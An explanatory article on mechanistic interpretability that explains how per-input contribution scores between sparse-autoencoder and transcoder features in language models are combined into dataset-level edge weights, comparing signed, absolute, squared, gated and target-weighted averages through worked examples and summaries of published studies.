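# Combining per-input contribution scores between neural-network features into dataset-level measures

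## What a contribution score measures on one input

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Most current work concerns language models, which read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. Researchers look for meaningful units inside the network and then study how earlier units bring about later ones. A contribution score is the amount of a later unit's value that a method attributes to an earlier unit on one input. Scores for the same pair of units can differ widely from text to text, so describing the model in general requires combining many scores into one figure. Which connections count as strong can depend on the rule used to combine the scores.

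Nearly all of these models are transformers. For each token, a transformer passes a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that works on one token at a time. The attention heads and the MLP add their outputs to the stream. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the earlier parts' outputs, and most methods for assigning credit start from that sum.

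### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, which makes single neurons poor units of analysis. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many of them. Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) formulates the hypothesis behind this search, which is that every activation can be approximated by a sum of a few vectors from a fixed list, each multiplied by a non-negative coefficient. A feature is one vector on this list. Its activation on an input is its coefficient in the sum for that input, which is zero for most inputs.

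A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a list from data. It takes a vector x from inside the model, computes the feature activations f, and rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(W x + b), x̂ = D f + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the activations, and the penalty keeps most activations at zero. In a hypothetical example from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), an SAE might split the model's activation on the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me" into a personal-pronoun feature, an indirect-object feature and a feature for playing sports.

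The reconstruction is never perfect. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The SAEs had 64 times as many features as the vectors had dimensions, but still missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variance. Marks and colleagues keep the missing part as an error term with its own scores. Scores between features alone leave out what this error term contributes.

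A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP, whereas an SAE only describes a vector at one place. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them roughly as sparse, accurate and readable as SAEs. In a blind rating of fifty features of each kind, they judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can write to the outputs of all later MLPs. When the largest version replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of the test prompts. That is impressive for a substitute, but because the match is only partial, a score computed on the substitute primarily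 describes the substitute rather than the original model.

In any pair, the source feature is the earlier one, whose contribution the score measures, and the target feature is the later one, which receives that contribution. The target's total is the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream, plus a bias. Its activation is the total after a threshold is applied, for instance by ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero.

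### Activation times gradient, and patching

Write a for the source's activation and h for the target's total. The cheaper of the two common scores is activation times gradient:

score = a × ∂h/∂a

The gradient ∂h/∂a is the rate at which the total h would rise if the source's activation a increased slightly. Multiplying the gradient by a applies that rate to the source's whole activation. For example, a source with activation 4 and gradient 0.5 gets a score of 2.

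The other form is patching. The researcher runs the model again with the source's activation replaced by another value, and records how much the target changes. Marks and colleagues define this effect for any quantity m that the network computes. In one of their examples, the paired inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If overwriting one neuron with its value from the plural input changes m a lot, that neuron matters for the choice of verb. Where no matched second input exists, they set the source's activation to zero. Their definition subtracts the original result from the altered one, so a source that raises the target gets a negative score when zeroed. Subtracting the zeroed result from the original instead makes that score positive, which matches the sign of activation times gradient.

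If the total is linear in a, the two scores agree exactly. Otherwise, activation times gradient is a first-order Taylor estimate of the patching result. Researchers accept the estimate because it takes less computation. Patching needs a separate run of the model for every source, while the gradient version, called attribution patching, needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all sources together.

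*SAGE* (2024) points out that the estimate can fail because the measured quantity may not change linearly, and a zero gradient can hide a real effect. Suppose a quantity equals the source's value, a, until a reaches 1, and stays at 1 beyond that. At a = 4 the gradient and the score are both zero, yet zeroing the source would lower the quantity from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients correct much of this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two values of the source; Marks and colleagues use ten. They found the simple estimate accurate for most features but too low for the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using large attribution scores to select candidate connections, then checking those connections with patching or ablation (removing the unit).

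Patching is also an imperfect measure. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, prefer to avoid interventions partly because of backup behaviour, in which other components may compensate for a removed one and shrink the measured effect. The two scores therefore measure slightly different things, one the source's contribution to the actual run and the other the effect of running the model without it.

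### Why the gradient through an MLP depends on the input

When an ordinary MLP lies between source and target, the chain rule splits the gradient into two steps, from the source to the MLP's output y and from y to the target:

score = a × (∂h/∂y) × (∂y/∂a)

Dunefsky and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the last factor. The source affects y through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the rest of the input determines which of those neurons are in a range where they respond.

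Even in a toy MLP with two neurons, the sign of a contribution score can depend on the context. Let a be the source's activation, fixed at 1, and let c be a signal from the context. The first neuron outputs ReLU(a + c − 5), the second outputs ReLU(a − c − 5), and the MLP adds three times the first output minus three times the second to the target's total. When c is 5, only the first neuron is on, so the gradient is +3 and the score is +3. When c is −5, only the second is on and the score is −3. When c is 0, both are off and the score is 0. Patching gives the same three scores, so the variation is not an artifact of using the gradient.

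A score can thus be correct for one input and still give little information about the next. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP. Patching on one text might show that this feature is important for some feature after the MLP. That result would not show whether a feature for English surnames is just as important for the later feature on another text, or whether there are texts on which the Polish-surname feature is active and the later feature is not.

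### The direct path between transcoder features

Transcoders remove this particular source of variation. The derivation that Dunefsky and colleagues give is short. Assume that the target is active, so that ReLU changes nothing, and leave its bias aside. The target's value is then e · x, where e is its encoder vector and x is the residual stream. Since x is a sum, the part that comes from one earlier MLP is e · MLP. Replace that MLP with its transcoder, whose output is the sum of its features' decoder vectors, each multiplied by the feature's activation (plus a constant). The term that belongs to a source with activation a and decoder vector d is

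score = a × (d · e)

Only the activation a depends on the input. The dot product d · e comes from the trained parameters alone, and researchers call it the virtual weight of the pair. With a virtual weight of 0.5, a source contributes 2 when its activation is 4, and 0.5 when its activation is 1. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors that the source writes between its own layer and the target's, then take the dot product of the sum with e.

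The factorization is useful in practice. Without reading any of the texts, Dunefsky and colleagues inferred from connections and activations that a feature in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, responds to semicolons in parenthetical citations. The texts that activated the feature most strongly confirmed this.

The formula assumes that the transcoder is a good copy of the MLP and that the target is active. Transformers also rescale the residual stream before each part reads it. Ameisen and colleagues treat the rescaling factor as a constant on each prompt, but it can change between prompts. A large fixed virtual weight also does not guarantee that a connection matters, because the two features may never fire together.

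Because these weights are constant, Ge and colleagues write that if a main contributor to a target is active again on a new input, one can largely expect the target to be active too, unless features with negative connections have also become active. This exception is important because the virtual weight fixes how much the source adds per unit of activation, but other features can still cancel that contribution.

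### What attention adds

The direct path covers only what passes between features at the same token. To reach a later token, information has to go through attention heads. A head does two things: it computes how much attention one token pays to each earlier token, and it applies a fixed matrix M to whatever it copies over. Both depend on the stream, and their product is far from linear. The standard remedy is to freeze the attention pattern, that is, to record it on the input at hand and treat it as a set of constants. With p for the attention from the target's token to the source's token, the score through one head becomes

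score = p × a × (e · M d)

The score is exactly proportional to a on that one input, but p has a different value on another input. If a head gives the source's token an attention of 0.8 in one sentence and 0.1 in the next, the same source activation contributes eight times as much in the first sentence. Several heads can connect the same pair of features, and their contributions add.

Ge and colleagues traced the inputs to a target feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets, using a string of digits with one pair of brackets nested in another. A single earlier feature, the source, supplied 104.1 percent of the target's activation at one token, 102.6 percent at a second and 314.2 percent at a third. Figures can exceed 100 percent because other features subtract from the activation, and most of the subtraction here comes from a feature for the closing bracket. The third figure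 is probably so high because that token comes just after the inner bracket closes, when the target's remaining activation is small relative to the source's contribution. On average, 83.8 percent of the source's contribution passed through one attention head, whose attention to the opening bracket weakened as the text went on.

Freezing attention patterns means that a source's score leaves out any effect it has by changing where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues show this with a prompt that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the scores trace this to the earlier "Sally" token but don't show why the head attended there. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly address this by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features,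 one at each of the two tokens. The version they settled on uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so its scores through MLPs are no longer linear, and they warn that such scores may be local to the prompt.

### The target's threshold

With attention and rescaling frozen and transcoders in place of the MLPs, the target's total is the sum of the contributions it receives. Its activation also depends on a threshold, so a source can add 2 to a total that remains below zero without changing the activation. The threshold rule differs between methods: ReLU keeps every positive total, JumpReLU keeps totals above a level set for each feature, and TopK keeps the k largest positive totals at each token and zeroes the rest.

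Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how much this matters for TopK. On five public pairs of SAEs, each pair one layer apart in a small Pythia model, zeroing one source feature changed the set of active features in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Features that entered or left the set made up most of the change in the activations. A gradient-based prediction that keeps the old set misses these features, and its median error on the main Pythia-70M pair was 0.739, where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. When Li used the same gradients to predict all the new totals and then reapplied the TopK rule, the error fell to 0.121. This suggests that the gradients predicted the totals largely correctly and that most of the disagreement with patching arose at the threshold.

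How far this carries over depends on the rule. On the one ReLU pair that Li tested, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5 percent of the change, because a ReLU activation grows smoothly from zero, whereas a feature that enters a TopK set jumps to a sizeable value. Ameisen and colleagues, who use JumpReLU, used their scores to predict one feature's influence on another over all paths, and compared this with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The rank correlation was 0.72. Scores of this kind track the effects of interventions, but loosely enough that a single score deserves some caution.

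### Ten inputs and four sources

The score between a source and a target can change from input to input because the source's activation, the gradient through an MLP, or attention changes. Whether the score affects the target's activation depends on the target's threshold. The table illustrates most of these effects with an invented example, listing what each of four sources, A to D, contributes to a target's total on ten inputs. The target has a bias of −1 and is active when its total is positive. B acts through an MLP, and its gradient changes sign between inputs.

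| Input | A | B | C | D | Bias | Total | Target's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | +2 | +3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
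| 10 | +2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

Suppose that zeroing a source subtracts exactly its score from the total. Patching then agrees with the table on inputs 1 and 2, where removing A lowers the activation by 2 and removing B lowers it by 3. On input 3, removing A lowers the activation by only 1, because it cannot go below zero. On inputs 6 and 7, B's score is −3, but removing B changes nothing because the bias alone keeps the target off. On inputs 9 and 10, D's score is −4, but removing D raises the activation only from 0 to 1.

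Which of the four sources matters most to this target? C has the largest score in the table, on a single input. A contributes on five inputs, but the target stays off on two of them. B raises the total on two inputs and lowers it by the same amount on two others. D never raises the total, but it keeps the target off on two inputs.

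## Signed, absolute and squared averages

The answer depends on how one turns each source's ten scores into a single number. A number that stands for a source-target pair over a whole dataset is an edge weight, and the three simplest edge weights are averages. For scores s₁ to s_N on N inputs, they are

signed mean = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

mean absolute score = (|s₁| + |s₂| + … + |s_N|) / N

root mean square = √((s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²) / N)

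Source B scores +3 on two inputs, −3 on two others and 0 on the remaining six. Its signed mean is therefore 0, its mean absolute score is 12/10 = 1.2, and its root mean square is √(36/10), about 1.90. The same arithmetic for all four sources gives:

| Source | Signed mean | Mean absolute score | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1.90 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.16 |
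| D | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.79 |

A and C tie for first under the signed mean, and B scores zero. D comes last if a researcher ranks these means from highest to lowest, but ahead of B if they rank them by size, ignoring sign. B comes first under the mean absolute score. Under the root mean square, C is far ahead because of a single input, and A comes last, although it contributes on more inputs than any other source.

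### What each average measures

Suppose, as before, that removing a source subtracts its score from the target's total. The signed mean is then how much the average total falls. The mean absolute score is the average size of the change, and the mean square (the root mean square before taking the root) is the average squared change. Removing B doesn't change the average total, but it changes the total by 3 on four out of ten inputs.

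Signed means add up across any number of sources, because a sum of averages is the average of the sums. In the example they sum to 1.2, and adding the bias of −1 gives 0.2, the average total over the ten inputs. The signed mean is therefore the natural choice for dividing a target's average value among its sources. However, this average is taken before the threshold is applied. The average activation is 1.8, because the threshold turns six negative totals into zeros.

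Mean absolute scores do not add up in this way. They sum to 4.0, but the four sources together move the total away from the bias by only 3.2 on average. The difference comes from inputs 9 and 10. On each, A adds 2 and D subtracts 4, so the absolute contributions sum to 6 while the total moves by only 2. B's 1.2 out of 4.0, or 30 percent, is therefore a share of the summed absolute contributions, not of the target's value.

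The mean square has a useful decomposition:

mean square = (signed mean)² + variance

For A this is 1 + 1, for B 0 + 3.6, for C 1 + 9 and for D 0.64 + 2.56. The variance is the average squared change from replacing a source's contribution with its own average instead of with zero. Using the average therefore halves the average squared change for A but does not reduce it for B. Squaring also gives large scores extra weight, which is why C's single score of 10 outweighs A's five scores of 2.

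Mean squares do not add across sources either. Removing A alone gives a mean squared change of 2.0, and removing D alone gives 3.2. Removing both gives 2.0 rather than 5.2, because the two largely offset each other on inputs 9 and 10. Averaging a source's scores without their signs loses the information about which other sources it opposed.

The size of the signed mean never exceeds the mean absolute score, which never exceeds the root mean square. The ratio of the first to the second measures cancellation across inputs. It is 1 for A, C and D, whose scores never change sign, and 0 for B. Publishing both the signed mean and the mean absolute score takes little effort and lets readers calculate the average upward and downward contributions separately. For B, with a mean absolute score of 1.2 and a signed mean of 0, these are (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 upward and (1.2 − 0)/2 = 0.6 downward.

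### When scores for one pair change sign

For many pairs, the choice between signed and absolute averages makes no difference. On the direct path between two transcoder features, the source's activation is never negative and the virtual weight is fixed, so every score for the pair has the same sign. The mean absolute score is therefore the absolute value of the signed mean, and both give the same ranking by size. The factor that rescales the residual stream varies between prompts but is always positive, so it does not change the sign of any score. The root mean square can still give a different ranking because it depends on how the activation is spread over the inputs, as A and C show.

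Signs can change once an MLP lies between source and target. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, a study of connections between SAE features, give the gradient across an MLP in a form that shows why. For two active features it is a sum over the MLP's neurons:

gradient = sum over neurons n of (vₙ × gₙ × uₙ)

vₙ is the strength with which the source's decoder vector drives neuron n, and uₙ is the strength with which the neuron's output feeds the target's encoder vector. Both come from the parameters, and only gₙ, the slope of the neuron's activation function at its current value, depends on the input. With ReLU the slope is 0 or 1, so the input only determines which of the fixed products vₙ × uₙ enter the sum. If all the products have the same sign, the gradient can shrink to zero but cannot change sign. The toy MLP in the previous section had one neuron with a product of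 +3 and another with −3, so switching between them reversed the sign of the score.

A single attention head with its pattern frozen cannot reverse the sign of a score, because attention is never negative, but two heads together can. Suppose that one head connects the source to the target with a weight of +1 and another with a weight of −1. If the attention from the target's token to the source's token is 0.8 in the first head and 0.1 in the second, the score is +0.7 times the source's activation. In another sentence where the two attention values are swapped, the score is −0.7 times the activation.

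Patching scores can also have opposite signs when the weight is fixed, because they depend on the difference between the source's activations on two prompts. With a virtual weight of 0.5 and activations of 4 and 1, replacing 4 with 1 changes the target by −1.5, and replacing 1 with 4 changes it by +1.5. If a dataset contains each pair of prompts in both orders, this source's signed mean is zero.

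Marks and colleagues avoid this problem for verb agreement by using as their metric the log-probability of the verb that suits the patched-in prompt minus that of the verb that suits the original. Swapping the prompts in a pair flips the sign of both the activation difference and the metric, so the product keeps its sign. This works because each prompt has a correct verb. A target feature inside the network has no equivalent, so its scores will cancel unless the researcher drops the signs.

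Some metrics remove the issue because they make every patching effect zero or positive. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the patched model's output and the original output, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they agree. But Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that this metric is useless for the gradient estimate. The divergence is at its minimum for the unpatched model, so the gradient there is zero and every component would score zero.

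### Absolute values before or after averaging

Much of the research that has required choosing an average is about circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the edges between them that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. The target in this research is usually a number computed from the model's output, such as the difference between the logits (raw scores) for the right answer and a wrong one.

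The phrase "average absolute effect" can mean either the average of the absolute scores, which is 1.2 for B, or the absolute value of the average score, which is 0 for B. The second measure keeps D's negative average from being treated as a low score, but B's positive and negative scores still cancel.

Edge attribution patching, the method of Syed and colleagues, uses attribution patching to estimate each edge's effect for every pair of prompts. It takes the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over the pairs, then keeps the k edges with the highest averages. The method recovered known edges better than an older search algorithm on two of three tasks with circuits known from earlier work, even though its scores tracked exact patching poorly on the one task where Syed and colleagues compared them (R² = 0.27).

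Marks and colleagues first average the signed effects over examples, then keep nodes and edges whose mean exceeds a threshold in absolute size. A node that behaved like B would drop out at any threshold. They would not detect the loss when testing the finished circuit, because that test also uses a signed average. They average the metric with only the circuit intact and again for the full model, subtract the value with everything ablated from both, and divide the first result by the second. Leaving out a source that adds 3 on some inputs and subtracts 3 on as many others does not change the circuit's average. By this measure, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement. A circuit could score this well on average while being wrong in opposite directions on different sentences.

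In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect over prompt pairs, but when they estimate it with attribution patching, they take the absolute value before averaging. They do this because positive and negative estimates might otherwise cancel and "erroneously" make a component look small. But under their definition, a component like B does have a contribution of zero, and the estimate would be 1.2 even with perfect gradients.

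The change makes more sense as protection against errors in the estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse these errors by adding the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let Δ be the gradient estimate of a patching effect and q the second-order term, which depends on how the gradient changes with the activation. The corrected estimate is Δ + q, and their reliability score is |q| / |Δ|. When the score is well below 1, the gradient estimate is usually sound. When it is near or above 1, the true effect may have a very different size or even the opposite sign. For instance, an estimate of +1 with a second-order term of −1.5 has a score of 1.5 and a corrected value of −0.5.

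Estimation errors affect the signed mean and the mean absolute score differently. If a component has a true effect of +1 on every prompt, but the estimates are +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, the signed mean is 0 and the component is missed. The mean absolute score is 1, so the component is detected. If the true effect is always 0 and the estimates are +1 and −1 equally often, the signed mean is correctly 0, but the mean absolute score is again 1, entirely because of error. Averaging absolute scores therefore misses fewer real contributors but includes more false ones.

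Accepting more false candidates to miss fewer components is reasonable for Kramár and colleagues, who use attribution patching to decide which components to examine first and then patch the highest-ranked ones exactly. Checking a false candidate takes one extra run of the model, whereas a missed component may never be checked. The tradeoff is worse for a researcher who publishes the averages as edge weights without exact patching afterwards.

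The order of summing and taking absolute values also matters across token positions within a single text. When all prompts follow one template (a fixed sentence pattern), Marks and colleagues treat the same feature at different positions as different nodes. For ordinary text, where positions do not correspond between examples, they first sum a feature's effects over all positions and then average over texts. The sum keeps signs, so a feature with an effect of +2 at one token and −2 at another scores zero for that text, and taking the absolute value of that score does not recover the effects. Kramár and colleagues keep positions separate, which leaves many more nodes to score. A 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B, a large DeepMind language model.

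### Ranking by highest score or by largest magnitude

After signed averaging, one can keep the edges with the highest scores or those with the largest absolute scores. In the ten-input example, the rule determines whether D can ever be chosen ahead of B. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the two rules serve different purposes. The first suits a researcher who wants the parts of a model that help it do a task, and the second suits one who wants everything with a strong effect on the task, including the parts that hurt. They observe that many studies select edges for one purpose and evaluate the result for the other.

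Their two measures follow this division. Both use faithfulness, which is 0 when a circuit does no better than a model with every component ablated, and 1 when it reproduces the full model's logit difference. Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and plot it against circuit size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. For CPR they keep the edges with the highest signed scores, and for CMD they keep the edges with the highest absolute scores.

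The method with the best average results on both measures was a variant of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. It takes gradients at steps between the two prompts' input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens), rather than between two values of a single activation, and the network computes the activations that follow from each step. These gradients correctly keep their signs, since a metric that rises by 3 and then falls by 2 along the way has changed by 1. The benchmark's edge scores must also keep their signs when the examples are combined, because the rule for CPR uses those signs. For CMD, the absolute value is therefore taken after averaging, so edges that behave like B still get a score near zero.

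Mueller and colleagues do not report both rules on both measures, but their results allow a comparison. The task is indirect object identification, where a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". For integrated gradients on GPT-2 Small, the CMD is 0.03. This is the average distance between circuits chosen by magnitude and the full model, so the circuits' average faithfulness must be between about 0.97 and 1.03. The CPR for the same method, model and task is 1.85. Circuits chosen by highest score thus favour the right name nearly twice as strongly as the full model does, because this rule adds harmful edges last.

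Uniform gradient sampling, another method in the benchmark, provides a check on this reasoning. It learns a value between 0 and 1 for each edge, so both rules choose the same edges. Its CPR on the same task is 0.97 and its CMD is 0.03, as expected if its circuits fall slightly short of the full model.

The effect of the rule varies a lot. On Gemma-2 2B, the integrated-gradients method reaches a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for the same name task. On arithmetic with Llama-3.1 8B, the CPR is 0.99 and the CMD is 0.00, so the highest-scoring edges give circuits about as strong as the full model, and the rule hardly matters. Where it does matter, a circuit made of the highest-scoring edges describes the model poorly because it performs the task better than the full model does. Such a circuit may still suit a researcher looking for the parts that support a behaviour.

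Ranking by highest score also depends on the order of subtraction. Syed and colleagues subtract the original activation from the other prompt's activation, while Mueller and colleagues do the reverse. With the same metric, an edge would get opposite signs under the two formulas. This would reverse a ranking by highest score but leave a ranking by magnitude unchanged.

Neither rule accounts for edges that offset one another. Mueller and colleagues also tested exact patching of one edge at a time. On Qwen-2.5 0.5B, this gave a CMD of 0.49 on the name task, against 0.02 for the integrated-gradients method. They suggest that the poor result may be due to the smaller number of examples they could run, but also that the effect of removing one edge may not predict the effect of removing many. This happens with sources A and D, where removing both disturbs the target no more than removing A alone.

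### Squared scores in SCALAR

Fillingham and colleagues use the root mean square to rank connections between the features of two layers. They want to compare kinds of SAE by how many of these connections a model needs to keep working. They sample activations of the source features, compute integrated-gradient scores for every source-target pair on each sample, and take the root mean square of each pair's scores.

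They then cut edges by this ranking. For each target feature, they set to zero every source with no remaining edge to it, run the part of the model between the two layers, and record the target's value. After computing all the targets this way, they run the rest of the model and measure the KL divergence between its output and the original model's, averaged over tokens and prompts. They repeat this for different numbers of edges, and the area under the resulting curve is the SCALAR score, where lower is better.

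An average that ignores signs fits this test because KL divergence is never negative. Damage on one prompt cannot cancel damage on another, and cutting an edge like B would show up on every input where B is active. One argument for squares over absolute values is that KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance near its minimum, where its gradient is zero. Doubling a small output error roughly quadruples the measured damage, and a mean square scales the same way.

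The match is incomplete because the scores measure changes in target features, while the KL divergence measures changes in the model's output. A change of 1 in one target feature may affect the output far more than the same change in another, but the ranking puts all pairs in a single list.

The choice of ranking also affects the comparison of SAEs. Fillingham and colleagues report that staircase SAEs, which let later layers reuse the features of earlier ones, had a SCALAR score relative to the number of possible edges about 63 percent lower than that of standard TopK SAEs across transformer blocks. The main tests used a toy model of 216,000 parameters. A ranking that placed the important edges earlier would lower the area for both kinds of SAE, but perhaps not equally, so the percentage depends partly on the use of the root mean square to rank edges.

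### Cancellation between paths on one input

The cancellation described so far comes from combining scores across inputs or token positions. Cancellation can also occur within the score for one component on one pair of prompts. A component can affect the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use its output. Its total effect is the sum of the two. If they have opposite signs, they can largely cancel before any averaging, and taking the absolute value or square of the total does not recover what was lost.

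Some cancellation between direct and indirect effects happens in the model itself. If a component adds 10 directly and a later layer subtracts 9 in response, the total effect is 1. Kramár and colleagues point out that small errors in estimating these effects can then cause a large error in the total. If the gradient gives the indirect effect as −9.9 instead of −9, an error of 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.1 instead of 1, and the component looks ten times less important than it is.

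Their remedy, GradDrop, is one of two corrections in their improved method, AtP\*. It runs the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates of a component's effect and divides by L − 1, because the estimate is zero when the component's own layer is blocked.

Suppose the model in the example has four layers, the component is in layer 1, and the indirect effect runs through layer 3. Blocking layer 1 gives an estimate of 0, blocking layer 2 or layer 4 leaves the estimate at 0.1, and blocking layer 3 leaves only the direct effect of 10. The four estimates add up to 10.2, and dividing by 3 gives 3.4. This is well above the true total of 1, so GradDrop does not recover the net effect. But it keeps the component on the list of candidates, which is enough if exact patching follows.

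Limited evidence suggests that such cancellation causes misses in practice. Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of the three MLP nodes whose ranks GradDrop corrected most. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which points to strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths. For attention nodes in Pythia-12B on one prompt pair, most of the improvement came from the other correction in AtP\*, which recomputes attention weights where the gradient is too flat to be informative.

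The second-order term can also handle this case. If the whole error in the example is second-order, then Δ is 0.1 and q is 0.9. The reliability score is 9, which marks the estimate as untrustworthy, and the corrected value is 1.0, the true net effect, including its sign. Zhang and Wang report that a five-step version of the correction reduced error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1 8B. This correction suits a signed mean better than GradDrop's, because GradDrop returns only magnitudes and so leaves no signs to average.

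## Averaging only where the target feature is active

The averages so far count every input equally, whether or not the target is active. In the ten-input example, the target is inactive on six inputs. An inactive target adds nothing to the residual stream, so totals of −1 and −4 have the same effect on the rest of the network. On input 9, A adds 2 but the target stays inactive, so the 2 has no effect through this target. A's signed mean still counts it as much as the 2 that A adds on input 1.

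Researchers can avoid this by dropping the scores on inputs where the target is inactive. The derivation of the direct-path score also supports dropping them, because Dunefsky and colleagues assume an active target when they divide its value among earlier features, and an inactive target has no activation to divide.

### Gated, conditional and target-weighted means

Write s for a source's score on an input and t for the target's activation on the same input. Three averages use t to decide how much each score counts:

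gated mean = (sum of s over inputs where t > 0) / (number of all inputs)

conditional mean = (sum of s over inputs where t > 0) / (number of inputs where t > 0)

target-weighted mean = (sum of t × s over all inputs) / (sum of t over all inputs)

The target is active on inputs 1, 2, 3 and 8, with activations of 4, 4, 1 and 9. A's scores on these inputs are 2, 2, 2 and 0. Its gated mean is therefore 6/10 = 0.6, its conditional mean is 6/4 = 1.5, and its target-weighted mean is (8 + 8 + 2 + 0)/18 = 1.0. For all four sources:

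| Source | Signed mean | Gated mean | Conditional mean | Target-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| D | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B, which ranked last by size, now ties with A because both of its negative scores fall on inputs where the target is inactive. The target-weighted mean ranks B above A because B contributes only where the target's activation is 4, while a third of A's contribution comes on input 3, where the activation is 1. C leads by a wide margin because its only contribution comes where the target's activation is highest.

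With a ReLU target, gated means also divide the target's average activation among the sources and the bias. The gated means sum to 2.2, and the bias of −1 applies only on the four active inputs out of ten, so it contributes −0.4. Together they give the average activation of 1.8. The signed means and the bias instead sum to 0.2, the target's average total. Conditional means and the bias sum to 4.5, the target's average activation on the inputs where it is active.

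For the direct path between two transcoder features, Ameisen and colleagues call the gated mean expected residual attribution (ERA) and the target-weighted mean target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). Let V be the virtual weight, a the source's activation, and E[…] the average over inputs. Then

ERA = V × E[a × 1(t > 0)]

TWERA = V × E[a × t] / E[t]

where 1(t > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. V comes out of the average because it is the same on every input. If A acts on the direct path with a virtual weight of 0.5, it must have an activation of 4 on each of its five inputs. Its average activation, counted only where the target is active, is 12/10 = 1.2, and half of that is the 0.6 in the table. Ameisen and colleagues prefer to weight by t because weak activations of a feature often have little to do with its main meaning.

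They compare ERA to averaging the attribution graphs of many prompts. An attribution graph shows the contribution scores on one prompt, and its feature nodes are the features active on that prompt. Averaging these graphs therefore conditions on the target being active, perhaps unintentionally, and the result depends on how missing edges are treated. Counting a missing edge as zero gives the gated mean. Leaving out graphs without the target gives the conditional mean. Averaging only over graphs that contain the edge gives 2 for A, 3 for B and 10 for C, and D has no edge to average.

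### Comparing edges into different targets

The gated and conditional means have the same numerator, so they differ only by a factor:

gated mean = (share of inputs where the target is active) × conditional mean

In the example the share is 0.4. This factor is the same for all edges into one target, so both means rank that target's sources identically. It differs between targets, so the two means can rank edges into different targets in opposite orders. If another target is active on 1 percent of inputs and a source adds 6 to it each time it is active, that edge has a conditional mean of 6, well above C's 2.5, but a gated mean of 0.06, far below C's 1.0.

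Adding a million inputs on which the target is inactive would push its gated means towards zero but leave the conditional mean and the target-weighted mean unchanged. For the rare target, the target-weighted mean is 6, against 5.0 for C. Compared with ERA, TWERA therefore gives more weight to high activations of the target and also removes the effect of how often the target is active.

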